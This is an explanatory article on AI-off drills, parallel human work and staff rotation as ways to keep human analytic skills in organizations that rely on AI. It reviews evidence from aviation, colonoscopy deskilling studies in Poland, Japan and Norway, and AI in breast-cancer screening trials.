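# AI-off drills and parallel human work: keeping analytic skills in organizations that rely on AI

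## What AI-off drills and parallel human work are

AI-off drills and parallel human work are meant to keep people who normally do a job with AI able to do it without AI. In an AI-off drill, staff do real or simulated work with the AI disabled for a planned period, as practice or as a test. In parallel work, a person and an AI each reach a conclusion on the same case without seeing the other's, and someone then compares the two. Two older practices are related. In blind re-analysis, a second person repeats a finished analysis from the original material without knowing the first conclusion. In staff rotation, people temporarily move into posts that don't use AI. "Unassisted work" means any work people do without AI help, whether their employer schedules it by shift, day, room or set of cases.

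Factories and airlines faced the problem of maintaining human skills long before AI, when automatic control took over routine work and left people to step in when something went wrong. Few organizations that have tried AI-off drills or parallel human work have measured whether people kept their skills, so much of the case for these practices still rests on evidence from factories and airlines.

### What each practice produces

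A software team might run an AI-off drill by switching off its coding assistant every Thursday afternoon and repairing a fault by hand. This gives the team practice, and it also provides evidence about the members' skills if someone chooses the fault in advance, knows the answer and scores the repair. Because the assistant is off, the drill doesn't test it.

A loan officer who writes down a decision on an application before opening the model's recommendation is doing parallel work. The officer practises the whole judgement, and the exercise also checks the AI, because each disagreement is a reason to go back to the file. The exercise provides evidence about the officer's skill only once someone finds out whether the officer or the model was right. Agreement is less reassuring than it looks, since both may have made the same mistake. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and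 colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical literature, reports a looser version from work on breast cancer care, in which the AI's output is hidden only until the human reader has decided.

In blind re-analysis, someone repeats an analysis without seeing the original result. For example, an accountant might work out a year's profit from the receipts without seeing the finished accounts. This mainly serves to check the finished accounts, whoever or whatever prepared them. The accountant also gets some practice, provided the second calculation doesn't use the same software as the first.

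An insurer uses staff rotation when it assigns each claims handler to a desk without AI for one month a year. The handlers get plenty of practice on real cases, but the insurer gets no evidence of anyone's skill unless someone records how the decisions turned out.

An AI-off test can provide evidence of people's skills without giving them much practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks at elite competitors in the ICPC, a university programming contest whose qualifying rounds forbid AI. Programmers who hand their practice over to AI are unlikely to get through those rounds, so the results help organizers see who can work unaided. But on one reading of the data, the rounds only select among people who already differed and don't change anyone's habits. Similarly, an employer who tests staff without AI once a year may learn more about their skills without improving them.

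### Three problems with different remedies

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a group of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated accounting system that didn't use AI. When they lost the system, researchers found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The natural remedy is to restore the lost practice, which a drill or a rotation can do.

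Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) likens it to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. In a randomized trial at the AI company Anthropic, also described in Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The assisted group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The trial covered only one task and one quiz, so it shows less learning in a single session but doesn't establish what happens over a career. Still, it suggests why an occasional AI-off afternoon is a poor remedy for trainees, who don't yet have the skill it is meant to refresh. They need instruction and many unassisted cases, preferably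 before they start using AI.

People may also pay less attention while the AI is present, so they still have the skill but don't apply it. The usual result is over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when they would have decided better alone. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) separates two forms of it. A doctor may miss a problem because no alert appeared, or may drop a correct judgement in favour of an incorrect recommendation. More unassisted practice does not obviously help someone who already works well without AI. Changing when the AI's answer appears might help, as might a reliance drill, which plants mistakes in the AI's advice to see whether people notice them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites earlier research in which training and instructions failed to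 prevent automation bias in both experts and beginners.

The literature often confuses these problems. Natali and colleagues, who call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition", found that medical writing conflates it with real skill loss and has no clearly defined way of measuring either. Some of the papers they reviewed treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as its consequence, though it could well be both. Medical writers also use the term mis-skilling, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, define as acquiring a flawed competence that passes for real learning.

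### Why assisted work hides the difference

Suppose four analysts each hand in an excellent report written with AI. The first is skilled and checked everything, the second is skilled but checked nothing, the third was skilled five years ago but no longer is, and the fourth never was. As long as the AI is right, their manager can't tell them apart by their reports. If the AI makes an error and it gets through, the manager knows that one of the last three was probably responsible, but can't tell from the report which one.

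Gan and Gan argue more generally that a person may perform better with a tool today while learning less from the work, and that a single measurement taken with the tool running cannot distinguish this from real improvement. A test without AI separates the careless but able analyst from the two who cannot do the work, but the manager needs an earlier unaided score to tell the lapsed analyst from the one who never learned. Even a measured drop has more than one possible explanation. For example, the finding that Polish doctors detected growths in fewer of their unassisted colonoscopies after AI came into their clinics might reflect fading skill, less effort or different patients.

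Asking people how they are doing is not a reliable way to find out whether they have kept their skills. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that doing a task through AI can feel like practicing it, even when the person could no longer do it alone, and that practitioners often play down their own decline. Their confidence is also an unreliable guide. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The AI's help raised their confidence even when it led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

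### Why skill fades and how practice restores it

The standard explanation of why unused skills fade comes from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. The less often people use a piece of knowledge, the harder it is to recall, as with a school subject they haven't touched since the exam. People develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Physical skills also deteriorate without use, starting with fine control of timing and force. An experienced operator who has only monitored a machine for years may therefore lack the skill to take over when it stops.

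Later studies also found that skills fade without use, but neither of the two analyses described here gives a time limit that applies to every skill. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pools 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without use, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about thirteen. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller analysis of workplace training, also found a moderate loss overall, but no clear linear relation between the length of the gap and the size of the loss. Gan and Gan cite evidence from flight simulators that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking that goes with them, such as knowing where the aircraft is and recognizing what has failed. That finding may matter more to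 analysts than the rates of decay.

Relearning is much quicker than learning. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students had barely practiced since, but they kept roughly three quarters of the speed they had gained and 60% of the improvement in quality. One more attempt, after a five-minute break, brought their speed back to its old level and recovered some of the lost quality. These were novices on a simple task, and part of the drop may have been due to the lack of a warm-up. But the pattern explains why occasional practice can be enough for someone who once had the skill, since they still have most of it and each use makes it easier to recall.

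Feedback matters because people are bad at noticing their own errors. Someone pressing on a dummy's chest cannot easily feel whether the compressions are deep enough. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and found that spaced sessions generally preserved skill better than a single course and that feedback improved compressions, though several of the studies had weaknesses. An analyst who works a case by hand and never hears the outcome has the same problem as the trainee, and may be rehearsing a mistake. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) proposes alternating periods of assisted and unassisted problem-solving, with performance feedback. The training results come from stitches and chest compressions, so applying them to judgement is an inference, though a reasonable one.

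### From the control room to AI agents

Bainbridge's larger argument was that designers automate because they think the operator unreliable, then rely on that same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, and the job no longer gives operators a way to acquire that skill. The supervisors of her day coped because they had once run the plant by hand, but she doubted that later generations could. She recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on operator training. At one plant she knew of, the staff had found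 their own solution, switching the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

The idea became policy in aviation. After an analysis of flight data showed more errors in manual handling, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, because continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce the skill. In its successor, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asked for manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, let the captain decide when to do it, and advised against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supported them. Some rules do set minimums. Gan and Gan note that a US airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days, and that nuclear reactor operators must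 work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay active. The same paper reports that in 2016 government auditors found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Between 2024 and 2026, doctors, researchers and employers applied the idea to AI. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians and unannounced breaks in AI service to test readiness. Results from the unaided cases would serve as a baseline for detecting drift in both doctor and AI. They also suggest quotas, which the FAA had warned against setting without evidence, and there is not yet evidence for any particular number in medicine. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites the FAA alerts as a precedent for policies such as one AI-free workday a week, but its own support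 for that figure is a computer simulation.

Unassisted practice is a pressing concern in late 2026 because AI now takes on such large jobs. A programmer whose tool suggests the next line of code still gets practice in understanding the fault, planning the repair and testing it. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which the length of task that AI could complete in half of its attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When an agent delivers finished work, the job no longer provides unassisted practice, so someone has to schedule it and pay for it.

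### Which skills to keep

People disagree about whether organizations that rely on AI should maintain their analytic skills. Some want a human reserve, meaning enough people who can still do the work, and check it, when the AI fails. Gan and Gan make the most careful case for this view. They argue that the better an automated checker becomes, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is running, so even a well-informed organization will tend to invest less in that skill. In their worked example, which uses assumed values, the organization with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors on a normal day and 21.5% when the checker first goes down. With a less informative checker, it catches 86.8% and 75.0%. The gap mostly closes within ten periods as people retrain, but retraining does nothing for decisions made in the meantime. Gan and Gan also point out that the European Union's AI Act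 requires competent human overseers for high-risk systems without specifying how they should stay competent.

The opposing view is that people have always let some skills go, usually with good reason. Satellite navigation weakened people's sense of direction, but most drivers accept the loss. Margondai and colleagues take the worry about AI seriously, but they also cite evidence that technology can help. Reviews covering more than a hundred classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, and a pooled analysis of over 400,000 older adults linked everyday use of technology with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. AI need not weaken its users either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* found that, among programmers who had passed the AI-free qualifying rounds, those whose practice had shifted further towards AI did better in the unaided contest, though these programmers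 were a highly selected group.

It is unclear how far the calculator precedent applies to generative AI. Earlier tools took over storage and arithmetic but left people to compose an argument or a diagnosis. Generative AI does the composing, a difference that Margondai and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis. Calculators are also rarely wrong, so their users seldom need the skill to spot errors.

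The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Gan and Gan do not call for preserving every old task, and they accept that simulations or designed exercises might maintain the skill of checking just as well. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, accepts that people will outsource some skills but argues in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) for keeping a core of "non-negotiable" ones, including verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. The camps disagree about how many skills to keep. Whether to keep a given skill depends largely on how often the AI fails, whether anyone would notice, and how much damage an error does before someone who can still do the work deals with it.

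## Colonoscopy: unassisted procedures alongside AI-assisted ones

The best evidence on how people work without AI once they are used to having it comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel and then draws it back slowly, inspecting the lining on a screen. The aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single examination misses about a quarter of them. Some are missed because bends or folds in the bowel hide them, and others because the endoscopist doesn't recognize them on the screen.

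The AI in these studies, called computer-aided detection, analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. It can only help with polyps that appear on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera, decides whether each box marks a real polyp and removes the polyps. Switching the AI off therefore takes away the boxes but doesn't change the rest of the doctor's job.

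Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one of these growths. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. But adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so a clinic's rate can change with its mix of patients even if its doctors' skill stays the same.

In randomized trials, doctors usually find more adenomas while the AI is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, cites a pooled analysis of 44 such trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Results from everyday practice are weaker. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit didn't keep the system. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal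 Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI detection leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

### A drop on the days without AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed a polyp-detection system as part of a trial called ACCEPT. The equipment automatically switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors performed both assisted and unassisted examinations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the doctors' unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic, while people got used to the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

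Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell in all four clinics, and the association between the introduction of AI and lower detection remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

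These doctors kept performing colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. Of the 1,382 examinations the study counted in that period, 648 (47%) were unassisted, or about 34 per doctor in three months. That was only 18% fewer unassisted examinations than in the earlier period. An employer designing a programme of AI-off practice would probably consider half of all cases generous, and it is far more than one AI-free day a week. If the AI caused the drop in the doctors' unassisted performance, doing about half of their examinations without it did not prevent that drop.

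### Possible explanations

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since a difference this large would turn up less than once in a hundred times if nothing had changed. But the drop was very uneven. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose smaller drop could be noise. By these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest.

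Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusually high one. That would explain why the clinics that started highest fell most. It doesn't easily explain why the average also fell, unless the whole group's results were unusually high that autumn by chance.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, which is the main reason the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later unassisted patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, and detection also fell among women in both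 age groups and among younger men. However, more than a third of cases had no recorded reason for the examination, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it.

Zhou thinks some of this confounding probably remains. The commentary also objects that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find, and that it is unclear whether the date determined the assignment of every later patient. Even if it did, that would only make the assisted and unassisted patients of the later period comparable with each other. The finding rests on comparing the months before the AI was introduced with the months after, and the assignment doesn't make those two periods comparable.

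Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work itself may also have had an effect, by leaving the doctors tired or short of time.

The AI-assisted results in the Polish study fit this suggestion well. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations, or 25.3%. That is also lower than their rate of 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. If the AI had helped as much as it does in trials and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 34%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower both the assisted and the unassisted rate, as would a general decline in attention if it also affected the days with AI.

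Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these numbers that AI looks useful when the assisted rate is compared with the unassisted rate from the same months, but not when it is compared with the rate before AI arrived. They suspect that trials elsewhere have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unassisted comparison were already used to having it. Zhou replies that nobody can support this without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

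Budzyń and colleagues favour reduced attention as the cause. They assume that people who regularly get help from AI come to rely on it, and become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while the AI was on, and another in which doctors reading breast scans found less when they expected AI support. The eye-movement experiment shows only what people do while the AI is running, so it could explain the Polish result only if the habit carried over to days without AI. That is plausible when days with and without AI alternate, but nobody measured the Polish doctors' attention.

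In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that had published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less gloomy account. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors hand part of a task to a reliable tool and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the hidden parts of the lining. This would do no harm with the AI on but would hurt performance with it off. The Polish figures give this account little support, though, because doctors who were using their attention better should have found more on the AI days, and they didn't.

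Real loss of skill is the least convincing explanation. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits. Physical skills usually take months to fade even without use, and these doctors were using theirs every week or so. They also found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers per examination as before. The growths they missed were therefore probably smaller or less dangerous, as one would expect from a less careful search. But there were too few serious growths to be sure.

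The Polish researchers Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the size of the fall, and its appearance in several clinics, pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But in their reply to the letters, they and their co-author Yuichi Mori call the study hypothesis-generating, and want high-quality clinical studies to find out whether the effect is real before anyone develops a remedy. The more cautious position is the better one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also treats the result as a signal that season, case mix or trends over time might still explain.

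### Alternate rooms and a complete break from AI

A Japanese hospital ran unassisted procedures alongside AI-assisted ones for much longer, and its doctors' unassisted detection didn't decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a unit that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023, with patients split equally between rooms with and without it. This amounted to a form of staff rotation. Doctors in the rooms without AI had no assistant to switch on, so nobody had to decide case by case when to practise. Rotating by room is also easy to run, because the hospital can use an ordinary roster and needs fewer AI systems. However, a roster can leave one doctor mostly in the AI rooms unless someone tracks each doctor's assignments.

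The researchers matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, leaving 4,712 patients, half from each set of rooms. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. The researchers tracked performance over time with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves one way when an examination finds an adenoma and the other way when it doesn't. A lasting change in performance changes the slope of the line. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

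*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this a reassuring signal and contrasts it with the drop in Poland. It explains part of the contrast by saying that the drop was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is a mistake because the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors. The editorial is more useful on the limits of the Japanese study, which took place at a single hospital, left out beginners and had developers of the AI system on its research team.

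The study also can't show how the doctors would have done if they had never used AI, because all of them worked both with and without it throughout. And three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed an unexpected difference in the Japanese data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it, from equal numbers of patients. Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

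In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese group answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, big enough for a doctor to see without AI. The group thinks the two sets of patients more likely differed in some way that the matching missed. This is a reasonable defence, but if the matching missed something related to cancer, it may also have missed something related to the ordinary detection rate. Such a difference between the rooms could hide a decline over three years only if it changed during that time. The group also accepts that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have varied too much in length, patients and methods to allow a definite conclusion.

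In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors at three clinics in Norway work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase, and the analysis included 5,013 in total. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, rather than counting adenomas. The doctor estimates a polyp's size by eye against an instrument in the picture, so this measure doesn't depend on laboratory results.

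That share was 29.7% before the AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Neither they nor the seven less experienced doctors showed a significant difference between the first and last phases. Three of the experienced doctors found more in the last phase than in the first, and the other three found less.

Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both results could be right. The Polish team tested doctors who still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian team tested doctors who had stopped using it. If doctors get into the habit of waiting for the AI's prompt, the habit should show while they still have the AI some of the time and wear off after they stop using it.

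Other differences between the two studies could also explain the contrast. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists gained nothing from the AI even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been unenthusiastic about it, and mention that some endoscopists find its sound disturbing. If they paid little attention to its prompts, they had little reason to depend on it.

The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths under five millimetres, which may well be the ones the Polish doctors got worse at finding. Although the Norwegian difference was not significant, the figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the same months. For example, more of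 the patients in the last phase had come because of symptoms.

### Doctors still in training

Most of this evidence concerns people who already had the skill. For trainees the worry is never-skilling, or failing to learn the skill in the first place, and the evidence on it is thinner and somewhat more encouraging. The less experienced Norwegians, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined the study, found polyps of the required size in 31.9% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 39.5% with it. After the AI was removed, the figure was 36.3%, but their patients were older by then. After adjustment, there was no real difference from the rate before the AI, so they apparently learned little from it that lasted.

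That result is based on few examinations in the last phase, when three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25. The last-phase examinations also took place an average of 17 months after the first-phase ones. Trainees might be expected to improve in that time anyway, so a lack of improvement could conceal some harm. But their detection rates may also have levelled off without any harm, as trainees' rates did after about 300 colonoscopies in research cited by Pedersen and colleagues.

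Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had learned with AI from the beginning to three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unassisted examinations that each did after qualifying. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The gap was proportionally wider for sessile polyps, flat growths that are easy to overlook, at 12.5% against 7.1%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have taken about a minute longer over the inspection, although the timing was missing for more than a third of cases. The researchers think frequent prompts during training may have taught these doctors to look more thoroughly.

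If that is right, AI can train doctors' visual skills instead of replacing them. But although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only three doctors with three others, so one unusually good or bad doctor could produce much of the difference.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, are more worried. They argue, in a letter printed with the Polish authors' reply, that people who use AI start looking for its markings instead of for polyps, and that trainees may never develop the systematic search of a good endoscopist. The AI will not make up for this, because current systems don't warn a doctor who has left part of the lining unseen or withdrawn the camera too fast. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic AI-off sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence and teaching on the growths hardest to recognize. They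 don't say how often to hold the sessions, and they cite no trial of them.

Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the AI to trainees first, because trainees are the ones it helps. The two recommendations are compatible, since a trainee could use AI for most patients and still do regular lists (the patients booked for one session) without it. The unassisted lists would show the supervisor whether the trainee can search alone.

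### Proposals for practice and monitoring

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to ensure that qualified doctors stay vigilant without AI and exercise good judgement when using it. They recommend deliberate AI-off practice, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing performance with and without AI separately. They also want AI systems to display their level of uncertainty and the part of the image that prompted an alert.

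Their case for separate audit is strong, because a single figure for all examinations would have hidden the Polish drop. A manager would have seen a detection rate of 24% for the months after the AI arrived, with no way to tell what the doctors could do alone. The case for their other main recommendation, AI-off practice, is weaker. The Polish clinics already had such practice in the form of routine work, since they did about half of their cases without AI, but nobody had designed it as practice. The doctors had no particular goal on the days without AI, and the study doesn't describe any feedback to them about what they had missed. A planned programme could add goals and feedback, which might make it work better, but no one has tried this in colonoscopy and measured the result.

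The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has taken up monitoring but not AI-off practice. Under its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), clinics should track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI, and may consider withdrawing the system if they see unwanted effects. The curriculum adds that a washout period, meaning a stretch of work without AI, "might also be needed" to observe how AI has affected doctors' own abilities. It doesn't present the washout as a way to preserve those abilities.

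This guidance is expert opinion. The society assembled 25 specialists and three computer engineers to draft statements, then held an anonymous vote that also included 65 other members. Every statement reached the 80% agreement needed to pass in the first round, and the one on monitoring got 92%. The drafters had planned to grade the evidence formally but found too few prospective studies. They voted in February 2025, six months before the Polish study appeared. The 92% doesn't apply to the washout period, which is in the explanatory text and not in the statement put to the vote.

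The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn the basics first. When other doctors pressed the point, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Lei et al*, agreed that it matters and said that robust evidence was still lacking. They mention simulation and psychological techniques as possible ways to protect skills, but they compare AI with the calculator and consider the loss of some skills acceptable in exchange for better use of a doctor's time. They make an exception for life-critical skills, such as resuscitation, but don't say whether finding an adenoma unaided is one of them.

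### Unassisted lists as a remedy

In the three main studies, the doctors who did more unassisted work didn't consistently keep their skills better. The Polish doctors did about half of their examinations without AI and their detection rate fell, while the Japanese unit had about the same split and saw no decline. The Norwegian doctors did a whole phase with AI and ended roughly where they had begun. Differences in patients, equipment and timing could explain all of this, so the comparison doesn't prove that unassisted procedures are useless. But it doesn't support any particular quota of them, and the Japanese result can't count as a success for rotation because nobody knows whether those doctors would have declined without it.

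More sessions without AI would be an odd remedy for the most likely causes of the Polish drop. If a different mix of patients or a heavier workload caused it, the doctors had lost no skill that practice could restore. If they had got into the habit of waiting for a prompt, more sessions without AI would help only if they used them to search differently, which might take a target for each session or a second look at the recording to see what they had missed. A long break from AI might also end the habit, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, but the habit could return with the AI, and patients seen during the break would go without whatever benefit it brings.

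Unassisted lists are much easier to justify as a way to measure how well doctors work alone than as a way to preserve their skill. A clinic that keeps some unassisted lists, and recorded its detection rates before buying the AI, can at least notice a fall and investigate the cause. To find out whether the lists also preserve skill, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unassisted work and follow them for more than three months. In all three studies, every doctor at a given site was on the same schedule.

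## Breast screening and diagnosis: people and AI judging the same case

Parallel work is easier with mammograms (breast X-rays) than with live colonoscopies because mammograms are stored images. Many breast screening services already had two people judge every mammogram separately before AI arrived, so they had the staff and rules for parallel work. They could try an AI alongside the two people or in place of one.

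### Double reading

In double reading, two trained readers, usually radiologists, look at a woman's mammograms separately. Each decides whether she can wait for her next routine appointment or should come back for more tests (a recall). If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, some services send the case to a third reader for arbitration, and others discuss it at a consensus meeting.

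*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes how double reading worked in Denmark. The 22 radiologists ranged from newly trained to having more than 20 years' experience, and neither reader of a mammogram saw the other's decision. The most experienced screening radiologist settled disagreements after seeing both decisions. That radiologist could also have been the second reader of the same mammogram, in which case the arbitration was hardly independent.

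A second reader raises the number of cancers found by 6–15% while keeping recalls low, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. Double reading is standard in more than 27 European countries, but it is expensive and many services are short of readers. That is largely why they are interested in AI.

Double reading gives people a lot of practice in searching images but much less feedback on what they miss. Swedish readers working without AI found about five cancers per thousand women, so a reader may go through 200 women's mammograms for each cancer found. If both readers miss a cancer, nobody knows until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. Readers learn more when they disagree, provided someone tells them both how the disagreement ended.

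### Where the AI enters

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 publications, found that services and researchers had added AI to double reading in three ways. The AI can act as an independent reader whose result counts towards the decision. It can act as a filter, giving each mammogram a risk score that determines how many people read it. Or it can mark the image for human readers, who make the decision themselves. Some systems combine the last two, so the score both removes a reader and influences the one who remains.

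These choices affect human skill because they determine how much unaided practice readers get. If the AI's reading counts as an independent vote, the remaining human reader still judges every mammogram unaided. If readers see the AI's score first, they lose that practice, even if they read as many images as before. A filter reduces the number of human readings, and the remaining ones are unaided only if the service hides the score.

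In one arrangement, the first reader doesn't see the AI's answer. If the AI agrees with that reader, its reading counts as the second one; otherwise, a second person reads the mammogram. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes a simulation of this method on more than 280,000 past examinations. The method reduced second human readings by up to 87% with no loss of screening performance. But because the simulation used stored decisions, it can't show how people would behave if they knew that the AI was the only other reader of most of their cases.

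### Two Swedish trials

ScreenTrustCAD, which reported its results in 2023, tested an independent AI reader on 55,581 screening examinations. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's result. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readings together did better than the usual two.

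*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a later study in which screening sites used AI as an extra reader after ordinary double reading and sent an arbitrator the cases that only the AI had flagged. The sites found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per thousand women, with few extra recalls.

Neither arrangement saves any reading, because two radiologists still read every case and someone has to review the cases that only the AI flagged. A service can save reading if it then drops one of the two radiologists. That halves the first round of human readings, though the service has to spend some of the saved time settling disagreements between the remaining radiologist and the AI.

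MASAI was a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in the Swedish screening programme. In the AI group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The radiologists could also see the AI's output as they read. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

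Sánchez summarizes the trial's three main analyses. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% less reading, or roughly 112 readings per hundred women instead of 200. The last analysis counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, often because screening missed them. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI group was not meaningfully worse off. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without, and wrongly recalled the same share of healthy women. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

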